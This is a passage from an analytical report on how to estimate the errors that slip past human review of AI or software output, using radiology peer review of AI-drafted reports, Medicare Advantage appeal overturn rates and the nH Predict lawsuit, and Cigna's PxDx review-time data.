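Much of the remaining variation in discrepancy rates comes from the mix of patients. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* points out that most disputes concern something the first reader missed, so they become more common as the share of abnormal scans rises. Suppose reviewers dispute 10% of reports on abnormal scans and none on normal ones. Equally good radiologists would then have a discrepancy rate of 1% in a clinic where one scan in ten is abnormal and 7% in a trauma unit where seven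 in ten are.

The disagreement rate also depends on who does the second reading. In one study that Geijer and Geijer cite, neuroradiologists disagreed with colleagues at their own institution in 2% of 1,000 cases. When subspecialists reread abdominal scans from other institutions, usually of patients with cancer, they disagreed in about 12% to 50% of cases. Geijer and Geijer caution that such studies used the subspecialist's reading as the reference standard, so every difference of opinion counted against the first reader.

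Finally, studies differ in what they count as a discrepancy. Second readers of one set of trauma scans disagreed with 30% of the original reports, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in 2.3% of cases. A summary could give either figure as the discrepancy rate.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers' own mistakes inflate the error count. If two radiologists each get 4% of reports wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 7.7% of reports (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). A scheme that assumes the reviewer is right counts all of these as the original reader's errors, so the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Brady cites a study of emergency X-rays with this pattern. Two observers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, and the estimated error rate for each was 3–6%.

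Now suppose the same two radiologists share blind spots, so that the reviewer also makes half of the original reader's errors. The original reader alone is wrong in 2% of reports, the reviewer alone in 2%, and both in 2%. They disagree on 4% of reports, which happens to equal the original reader's true error rate. But the reviewer is wrong in half of those disagreements, and the review misses half of the original reader's errors.

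With real scans, the truth is rarely known well enough to check such calculations. A computer simulation published in 2024 avoided this problem by setting the truth in advance. It included 100 simulated radiologists who graded an abnormality on a three-point scale and were wrong 17% of the time. Simulated reviewers, with error rates from 13% to 22%, then rechecked 90 scans per radiologist. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times and compared the measured error rates with the preset 17%.

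A single review per scan gave an error rate of about 26%, which was 9.4 percentage points too high. A majority vote of three reviewers on each scan still overestimated the rate by about three points, because the majority was sometimes wrong. When all the reviewers had an error rate of 22%, higher than that of the radiologists they were checking, single review overestimated the radiologists' rate by 15 points.

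The designers also tested a correction. Three reviewers first read the same 300 scans, and the pattern of their agreement gives the probability that a dispute reflects a real error. For example, if the original reader chose the lowest grade and the reviewer chose the middle one, there was a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the original reader was right, and a 6% chance that both were wrong. Each later dispute then counts as a fraction of an error instead of a whole one. This brought the estimate to within 0.6 points of the true value, with the same total number of reviews as the single-review method.

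The correction accounts only for honest mistakes. The simulated reviewers recorded every disagreement, never skipped a case and did not have to worry about offending colleagues, so the simulation does little to explain why real RADPEER rates are so low. The method also infers the truth from agreement, so it would miss an error that all the reviewers made. Its designers work for a company that has applied for a related patent.

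### Reports that radiologists wrote from an AI draft

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, used a much better form of peer review to study AI drafts in routine care. At Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, an AI model drafted a report for each X-ray within seconds. Radiologists could load, correct and sign the draft, and did so for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they started using the drafts. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

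For the peer review, the researchers randomly sampled 800 signed reports, 400 written with the AI and 400 without. Half of each group were on chest X-rays. The reviewers interpreted each X-ray themselves and then scored the report from 1 to 4 for clinical accuracy. They didn't know who had written it or whether the AI had helped, they never reviewed their own work, and they saw no later scans. This design avoided most of RADPEER's problems.

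The accuracy scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.41), but the study could have missed quite a large difference. Huang and colleagues explain in the supplement that they chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.15, which corresponds to average scores about 0.3 standard deviations apart. A simpler test, which is easier to relate to error rates, would count each report as having a serious error or not. With 400 reports in each group, and serious errors in 4% of those written without AI, the rate with AI would have to reach about 9% for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Unlike the MASAI breast screening trial, the study also had no preset limit on how much worse the AI-assisted reports could be.

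Two other features of the study limit the comparison. The reviewers were unanimous on only 61% of the reports, and this inconsistency makes a real difference harder to detect. Radiologists also chose when to use the draft, and may have used it more often on straightforward X-rays.

Even a much larger study of this kind would not give an escape rate, because the reviewers scored only the signed reports. Northwestern's database kept the drafts too, so the reviewers could have scored both versions of the 400 AI-assisted reports. The researchers measured how much radiologists edited the drafts, but did not separate corrections from changes of style. Radiologists typically changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 in the draft of a chest report, and 63 for other X-rays.

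Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it. There were 17 among the AI-assisted reports and 16 among the others, or about 0.14% and 0.13%. Radiologists write an addendum only after someone notices a problem. If the usual estimated error rate of 3–5% holds for these X-rays, between one error in 20 and one in 35 led to an addendum. Addenda are therefore a poor way to detect a change in quality, although they may be the only measure a hospital collects routinely. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes Northwestern's follow-up study of 52,230 CT scans, in which AI drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report. The only evidence on quality in the article is an unchanged rate of addenda.

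Another part of the Northwestern study shows how an escaped error can count as a correct result. The researchers tested whether the AI could flag urgent cases of collapsed lung, and took the radiologists' signed reports as the truth. The AI flagged 24 of the 33 cases recorded in those reports. If the AI and the radiologist had both missed a collapsed lung, the study would have counted the AI as correct for not flagging it.

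### AI drafts that no radiologist had checked

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared AI reports with radiologists' own in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*. They took chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul and had five AI models write a report on each. Three chest radiologists then used the RADPEER scale to score all six reports on every patient, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them.

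| Author of the report | Scored 3b | Scored 2b or 3b | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 10 words |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 5 words |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 19 words |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 46 words |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 32 words |

No radiologist had checked or corrected the AI reports, so their scores give AI error rates, which are only an upper limit on escape rates. If a hospital with similar patients used AIRead and judged its reports the same way, serious escaped errors could affect at most 5.3% of signed reports, and fewer if the radiologists caught any. Lim and colleagues did not test how many errors radiologists would catch.

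The radiologists' own 13.9% in Seoul is more than a hundred times the rate in Houston's mandatory reviews, where radiologists gave scores of 3b or 4b to 0.11% of their colleagues' reports. Several differences may help explain the gap. Two-thirds of the Seoul patients had an abnormal X-ray according to the original report, and the reviewers had no named colleague to protect. They also saw six reports on each patient. If one of the AI reports mentioned fluid around the lung, a reviewer could look for it and mark down the five-word report that had left it out. Lim and colleagues add that a national doctors' strike had overloaded the senior radiologists for part of the study period.

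The blinding was probably incomplete, since a reviewer could easily tell a 275-word report from a five-word one. The percentages also come from 1,434 ratings, three for each patient, and repeated ratings of one X-ray carry less information than the same number of ratings spread across different X-rays. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* gives the same warning about another comparison, in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports across 8,580 ratings each. The best result in Seoul also calls for caution because the paper lists an affiliation with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

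The patients had also had a CT scan on the same day, so Lim and colleagues could check the reports against a standard that didn't depend on the reviewers. The scans showed fluid around the lungs in 202 patients. The radiologists' reports had mentioned it in 43% of these patients and AIRead's in 68%, though AIRead also raised more false alarms. In ten patients the CT showed miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, which neither the radiologists nor any of the five models had reported. Some were probably invisible on an X-ray, and a second reader working from the X-ray alone might well have agreed with all six reports on each patient.

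A text-only check can cover far more reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists read the text of 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, looking for contradictions, wrong sides, wrong units and similar slips. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had already reviewed them, much as a radiologist reviews an AI draft. Even so, 4.6% contained at least one error. The true share of faulty reports must be higher, because without the images the auditors could not detect findings that were missing from the entire report. When three other radiologists were asked to find the errors in 300 of the faulty reports, they identified and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors.

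### From scores to peer learning

Many departments have stopped scoring random cases and moved to peer learning. Radiologists submit cases they learned from, including good catches as well as mistakes, and discuss them in a meeting. At Lahey, nobody at the meeting is told whose case it is. Sharpe (2023) argues in *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement* that a department can't understand its errors unless people reveal them, which requires a culture that avoids blame. Sharpe had earlier told Orenstein that his group reviewed tens of thousands of scans a year and had "relatively little to show for it". In a 2022 survey of American College of Radiology members, 53% of respondents used peer learning, though only 6% of those invited replied.

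At Lahey, radiologists reported 64 discrepancies in ten months under RADPEER. In ten months of peer learning, they reported 488, along with 396 good catches. The discovery rate rose because the radiologists had become more willing to report, presumably not because they had become nearly eight times worse.

This may well be better for patients, since a department can only correct the mistakes it hears about. A meeting could also reveal that an AI model often confuses left and right, which would not be apparent from a column of scores. But the 488 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted how many reports the radiologists had looked at and found correct. David Larson, who developed the model that Lahey adapted, acknowledged to Orenstein that peer learning doesn't produce the numbers that administrators often want.

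The two approaches can run side by side. The American College of Radiology has announced that RADPEER QI, which combines scored review with peer learning, will replace RADPEER. To measure escaped AI errors, a department would also need a random audit that hides the names and scores each signed report alongside its AI draft. Volunteered cases are a form of selective verification, as are health insurance appeals, where a refusal is usually reviewed again only if a patient or doctor asks.

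## Insurance denials: what overturned appeals reveal

In the United States, patients often need their insurer's permission before a treatment. The doctor or hospital requests this permission, called prior authorization, and staff at the insurer or its contractor decide whether the treatment is medically necessary and whether the patient's plan covers it. If they deny the request, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it, or appeal for a fresh decision. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that patients win.

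A successful appeal may be the first sign that a medical reviewer signed off on an algorithm's wrong recommendation. But few patients appeal, so the overturn rate is based on a small and unusual group of cases.

Most of the data concern Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. An appeal goes first to the insurer that issued the denial. If the insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

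### Skilled nursing admissions

Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study of requests to enter these facilities. It covers June 2024 and 19 Medicare Advantage organizations, the parent companies of Medicare Advantage plans. They insured 29.3 million people, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

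The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%.

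These figures are not error rates. The 97% describes only the denials that somebody appealed, but LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a response from an association of care providers, treats it as showing how often contractors' algorithms or AI tools "get the decision wrong".

Out of 10,000 requests, the insurers would deny 1,200. Patients would appeal 216 of those denials, winning about 205 appeals and losing about 11. The other 984 denials would stand because nobody appealed them.

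The insurers reversed at least 17.1% of their denials (0.18 × 0.95). The share they would have reversed if everyone had appealed depends on the 984 patients who did not. It would be 17.1% if none of those patients would have won and 99.1% if all of them would have, since only eleven denials were upheld on appeal. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the patients who did not appeal.

The same calculation works for any appeals system. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *o* is the overturn rate, the share of all denials that would fall on appeal lies between

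*a* × *o* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *o*).

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate moves the range upwards but does not change its width.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing appeals:

| Assumption about denials that nobody appealed | Share of all denials that would fall on appeal |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 17.1–99.1% |
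| They would fall no more often than the appealed ones | 17.1–95% |
| They would fall at least half as often as the appealed ones | 56–99.1% |
| They would fall exactly as often as the appealed ones | 95% |
| They would fall at least as often as the appealed ones | 95–99.1% |

The second row is plausible if doctors save their time for cases they expect to win. That assumption lowers only the upper limit, and not by much. The last row would apply if the patients with the strongest claims were too ill or too poorly supported to appeal. Many people may also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Potter (2026) writes in *Half of Denials Get Reversed* that most people don't know they can appeal.

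Changes over time provide a little evidence about denials that people don't appeal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers all types of care. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than eight in ten appeals in every year. If people had been appealing only their best cases, the extra appeals should have lowered the overturn rate sharply. The denials people would appeal next may therefore be about as weak as the ones they already appeal, but the trend is weak evidence about the rest of the 88% that went unappealed.

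### High overturn rates and high denial rates

Skilled nursing had by far the highest overturn rate of the three kinds of care the inspector general examined. The other two were inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give intensive therapy after events such as strokes, and long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the figures. The last two columns below can be calculated from the first three.

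| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Range for all denials | Requests denied, then approved on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1–99.1% | 2.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3–82.3% | 7.2% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0–77.0% | 8.4% |

Known reversals are a similar share of denials in all three rows, and skilled nursing has the fewest per request, although its decisions look much the worst by overturn rate alone. Someone who asked for inpatient rehabilitation was more than three times as likely as someone who asked for skilled nursing to receive a denial that the insurer later reversed.

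The low overturn rates for the two hospital types are also consistent with selection. People appealed those denials about twice as often, so the appeals may have included more weak cases. Or the insurers may have defended those denials harder because the care was expensive. KFF gives average Medicare payments of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for skilled nursing.

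### Two national overturn rates

KFF has published two overturn rates for Medicare Advantage as a whole that seem to conflict, 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025. The 2025 rate comes from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests, patients appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed. If patients had appealed every denial, insurers would have overturned between 9.3% and 97.8% of them, depending on how many of the unappealed denials they would have reversed.

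The 2024 and 2025 figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that insurers became less willing to reverse themselves. The 2024 figure comes from counts that insurers send to the federal government, and it includes appeals that succeeded only in part. The 2025 figure comes from percentages that a new rule required insurers to post on their own websites. It covers only standard requests, because insurers did not have to publish appeal results for urgent ones, and most did not. KFF used the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which have 69% of enrolment, and weighted each by its number of members.

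Weighting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One decides 900 appeals and overturns 90%, and the other decides 100 and overturns 40%. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, while weighting by membership gives 65%. Real insurers differ this much. In 2024 patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health but only 1.6% at Kaiser, which also had the lowest overturn rate. Weighting by membership gives Kaiser far more influence on the average than pooling the appeals would.

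Nobody can weight the 2025 calculation by number of appeals, because insurers did not have to publish that number. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. Potter describes a Bloomberg analysis of the same disclosures in which patients won "roughly half the time". That figure is lower still because the analysis combined Medicare plans with other types of insurance that have lower overturn rates.

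### A random sample of denials

Most denials are never appealed, but an auditor can sample from all of them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. Each insurer listed every denial it had issued in the first week of June 2019. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials, of which 247 were eligible. They took proportionally fewer cases from the insurers with the most denials, to limit the paperwork, and weighted the results to correct for this.

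Specialists in coverage rules read each file. If a case depended on medical need, a physician also read the patient's records. If that physician thought the treatment unnecessary, the denial counted as proper. Three physicians had to agree that the treatment was necessary before a coverage specialist checked the remaining rules. This procedure favored the insurer's decision, so it probably made the count of improper denials slightly low.

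An estimated 1,631 of the 12,273 denials that week, or 13.3% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

The investigators found that only 343 of the 1,631 improper denials (denials of requests that met the coverage rules) had been reversed within three months. Those 343 were 2.8% of all denials. If each improper denial counts as an error, the discovery rate was about 21%. In the sample, insurers reversed every improper denial that somebody appealed.

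The audit and the appeals data for 2019 look very different. People appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. The bounds calculation shows that anywhere from 6% to more than 98% of all denials could have been overturned if every one had been appealed. The audit's 13.3% is near the bottom of that range. Improper denials that nobody had reversed made up about 10.5% of all denials, which implies that roughly 11% of the denials nobody appealed were improper. The overturn rate for appealed denials was more than seven times as high. Either people were good at choosing which denials to appeal, or insurers reversed many denials that the auditors would have accepted.

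The 2019 sample covered all types of care and was too small to give separate estimates for each, so that 11% may not hold for skilled nursing. If it did, about 26% of the denials in the skilled nursing study should be overturned. The inspector general plans to fill this gap with "an in-depth review of a sample of case files" on care after a hospital stay, according to LeadingAge.

Insurers disputed the 2022 report's emphasis more than its arithmetic. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes their trade association, AHIP, which pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If 13.3% of the remaining 5% were denied improperly, improper denials were about 0.7% of all requests. That figure is closer to an escape rate because it is a share of all requests, although the 13.3% matters to someone whose request was denied.

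Random audits that measure the rate of inappropriate denials are rare. The federal agency that runs Medicare checks samples of denials every year, but HHS OIG notes that the agency does not calculate how many are inappropriate. UnitedHealth's recent review could not have supplied a rate either. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review examined how the company develops its medical policies and found minor problems, but did not evaluate how staff apply the criteria to patients.

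### Why an insurer might reverse a sound denial

An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was reasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a hospital forgets to attach the therapist's notes and sends them with the appeal, the first reviewer made no mistake on the evidence available. The patient's condition may also change during the appeal. LeadingAge reports that skilled nursing appeals took six days on average, and a patient who could manage at home when the request was denied might no longer be able to when the appeal is decided.

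However, new paperwork in an appeal doesn't prove that the original file was inadequate. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. The provider appealed with additional information and won five weeks after the original request. The physicians on the audit panel found that the first request had already contained enough information, although someone reading only a summary of the appeal would think the new information had settled the matter. In another case, an insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier Botox treatment that it already had on file.

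Insurers also have a reason to overturn their own denials. If they uphold a Medicare Advantage denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower the plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to concede them. A 95% overturn rate could therefore partly reflect appeals that insurers did not think were worth contesting.

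Some evidence fits this explanation. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces have no automatic outside review. KFF put their 2025 overturn rates at 47% and 43%, respectively, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed Medicaid denials without that pressure. Overturn rates also varied among Medicare Advantage insurers, which all face the same outside review, from 40% at Kaiser to more than 90% at Centene in 2025. For inpatient rehabilitation, rates ranged from 14% to 86%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

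The spread in overturn rates does not show which insurers make the most mistakes. The insurer at 14% may decide carefully the first time, so few appeals deserve to succeed, or its appeals staff may repeat the original mistakes. The insurer at 86% may issue careless denials or have an unusually generous appeals department. Kaiser is a special case because it generally operates its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and reviewers may disagree less to begin with.

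The audit allows a rough estimate of how many reversals correct a real mistake. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or nearly 6%. The following year's audit found that 2.8% of denials were both improper and reversed. Together, these figures suggest that about half of reversals corrected a denial that the auditors would have called improper. This estimate is very loose because the two figures come from different years and different groups of insurers. The confidence interval for the 2.8% is also wide, from 1.4% to 5.7%, so the share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all.

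The auditors' standard is also debatable. Several of the denials they faulted were based on an insurer's own rule, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare had no such requirement, but its guidance at the time was too vague for HHS OIG to say whether the insurer was allowed to add one. A reviewer who correctly applied the insurer's rule, or an AI configured to apply it, would have produced an improper denial without making a mistake.

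### Whether the AI was at fault

None of these figures is an AI error rate. The published federal data don't record whether software recommended a denial. The inspector general has asked the government to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, but not the use of AI.

The contractor's name is the best available clue to the software's role, since naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. But naviHealth's 97% overturn rate is only slightly above the average. Its share of requests and its denial rate imply that it issued about 58% of all skilled nursing denials. If people appealed those at the same rate as the rest, insurers overturned about 92% of the other appealed denials. A gap of five percentage points between two very high rates is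 weak evidence against the software, especially since the appeal could be the first time the insurer's own staff reviewed a contractor's decision.

People also disagree about whether the tool is used to decide coverage. LeadingAge says naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine prior authorizations and lengths of stay. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, says the tool is a guide for providers and families and "is not used to make coverage determinations".

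That disagreement is central to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

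The suit is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the figure comes from the complaint's allegation that patients won about 90% of appeals. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both allegations are true, the insurer reversed about 0.18% of denials, and the share it would have reversed if everyone had appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

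The inspector general's 97% does not confirm the 90% either. The 2026 study counted requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, whereas the dispute over Lokken's care concerned when coverage should end. LeadingAge notes that facilities typically submit two to four further requests during a stay, which the study left out. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for the two hospital types, so the tool cannot explain their high denial rates.

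The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence that something changed, but either the software or new instructions to staff could have caused the rise, and it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The families could therefore win by proving that software replaced the doctors, without proving how often the software was wrong. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, how its internal AI Review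 Board oversaw the tool, and how naviHealth evaluated the coordinators who recommended care. The company did not have to hand over the tool's data or source code.

Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about insurance premiums.

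Separating the tool's errors from the reviewers' would require the tool's original estimate for each patient, because the appeals data don't show whether the reviewer followed it. Suppose nH Predict estimates 30 days of care and a reviewer stops payment after 15. If the patient wins an appeal, the reversal corrects a human decision that went against the software. If the tool had instead estimated 15 days and the reviewer had followed it, the same reversal might expose an AI error that escaped review.

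Case files can sometimes separate human mistakes from software faults. The 2022 audit also examined 183 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. One happened because an employee misunderstood the rules on which facilities were in the insurer's network. Another happened because a claims system failed to send certain bills for manual review and picked the wrong tax number, which made a physical therapist appear to be out of network. The insurer found that this fault might have affected 163 other requests. If only one provider had complained, the fault would have added just one reversal to the overturn rate.

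### Approvals

Appeals don't expose wrongful approvals. If an AI recommends paying for an unnecessary operation and the reviewer agrees, the patient gets the operation, the hospital gets paid, and neither has a reason to appeal. In the skilled nursing study, 88% of decisions were approvals. The investigators in the 2022 audit sampled only denials, so their audit missed wrongful approvals too.

Appeals can't expose wrongful approvals, which affects comparisons between tools. If an insurer adjusted its software to recommend fewer denials, both denials and appeals would fall. Some of the new approvals would correct earlier mistakes, but others would be new mistakes that appeals would miss. Estimating the escape rate for all decisions would also require a random sample of approvals.

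Records of review time can cover both approvals and denials, whether or not anyone complains. They are central to another lawsuit, which alleges that doctors using the insurer Cigna's PxDx system denied claims in batches, at about one per second.

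## Review-time records: what seconds per case can prove

Professionals usually sign off a computer's work in software that keeps an audit log, a timestamped list of each user's actions. The log might show that a doctor opened a drafted note at 9:00:00, scrolled down at 9:00:06, changed a word at 9:00:31 and signed at 9:00:40. The dwell time, from opening to signing, is 40 seconds. The doctor may have spent that time reading the note closely or thinking about something else.

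Dwell time can also overstate or understate how long a review took. If the doctor takes a phone call with the note on the screen, the clock keeps running. If the doctor checked the patient's blood results in another program before opening the note, the log doesn't count that work. Some systems let a reviewer sign 50 items with one click, and the time per item is then the total divided by 50.

Leaving a case window open makes the logged time longer than the actual review, so it does little to weaken a claim that someone reviewed too fast. Work done outside that window is a more serious problem because the log misses it, and anyone relying on a short dwell time has to rule it out.

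### Cigna's PxDx system

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a system that the US insurer Cigna has used to process bills for treatment that patients have already had. In an undated fact sheet, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is on a list of codes that justify the procedure. For a vitamin D test, the list has more than 200 codes. If the code matches, Cigna pays automatically, as it does for 94% of these claims. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can sign a denial. No doctor looks at the automatic payments, so review times can't help find wrongful approvals in this system.

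In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on internal Cigna documents that it had examined with The Capitol Forum. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which would be 0.2 seconds per claim.

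Cigna rejects this account. *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, from Becker's, quotes a spokesperson who called PxDx "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and said the press had grossly mischaracterised it. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described it as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Healthcare Dive, citing Cigna, also reported that PxDx does not use AI, which is consistent with ProPublica's description of a list of approved codes. In its answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) still denied that it is an algorithm, although most programmers would use that word for any fixed code-matching procedure. Cigna admitted using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary.

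If Cigna is right, mistakes that pass through PxDx are ordinary software errors rather than AI errors. The review-time calculation is the same either way, because a doctor is signing off on a computer's recommendation.

### What an average can prove

Suppose that a real check of a claim takes at least 60 seconds. If a share *p* of the denials had one, those checks alone add at least 60 × *p* seconds to the average, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. The average was 1.2 seconds, so *p* can be at most 1.2 ÷ 60 = 2%. A larger share would push the average above 1.2. In general,

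largest possible share with a real check = average time ÷ shortest time a real check takes.

This is Markov's inequality. It holds however the review times are distributed, but the result depends heavily on how long a real check takes.

| Shortest time for a real check | Largest share of denials that could have had one | Out of 300,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 24% | 72,000 |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
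| 30 seconds | 4% | 12,000 |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

These are maximums, and the true share could be zero. If every denial took at least 0.2 seconds, the 60-second maximum falls slightly, to (1.2 − 0.2) ÷ (60 − 0.2), or about 1.7%.

Cigna could reasonably argue that 60 seconds is too strict. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in the same lawsuit, the company said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that they could do this efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

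The batches make the average harder to interpret. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, also from Becker's, Cigna sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, a full batch takes one minute. A doctor could spend that minute on one claim and ignore the other 49, which is the 2% case. Or, if all 50 claims are for the same test, the doctor could scan them for one that doesn't belong. No claim would then get a full minute, but the doctor might still notice an obvious mistake.

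The number of denials also limits the average time per claim, without relying on the disputed 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reports that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds, or 9.5 seconds per claim if the director did nothing else. At most 16% of the claims could have had a 60-second check in that time. Checking every claim for a minute would have taken about 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in the two months, including nights and weekends. Because the calculation counts the whole working day, it includes any time the director spent reviewing claims outside the software. It relies on former Cigna doctors, who said that the numbers in the company's spreadsheet were denials. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

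A high average review time proves much less than a low one. Review time could average 60 seconds per case even if reviewers clicked through 99% of cases instantly and left the other 1% open for 100 minutes each.

None of these figures is an error rate. An average of 1.2 seconds is compatible with 300 escaped errors (0.1% of the 300,000 denials) or 30,000 (10%). As ProPublica describes it, the average also covers only denials. If a doctor studied a claim for three minutes and decided to pay it, the average would exclude that claim, although this is the kind of review that catches an error.

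More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. One patient in ProPublica's report appealed Cigna's denial of a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer later ruled that the test had been necessary.

### The lawsuit

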